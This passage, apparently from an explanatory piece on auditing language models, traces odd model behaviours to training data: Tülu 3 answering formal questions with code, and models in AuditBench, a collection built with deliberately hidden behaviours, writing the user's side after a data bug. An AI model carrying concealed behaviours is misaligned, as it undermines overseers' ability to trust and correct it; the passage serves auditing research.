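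Murray and colleagues also found that Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with computer code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in one set of coding problems. This could plausibly explain the behaviour, but they present it as a correlation.

A mistake in the data can be the easiest cause to confirm. *AuditBench* (2026), which presents a collection of models with deliberately hidden behaviours, reports that some of these models had begun writing the user's side of the conversation. In an average of 11.2% of the training pairs for one method, a bug had put a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Retraining the affected models on corrected data removed the behaviour.
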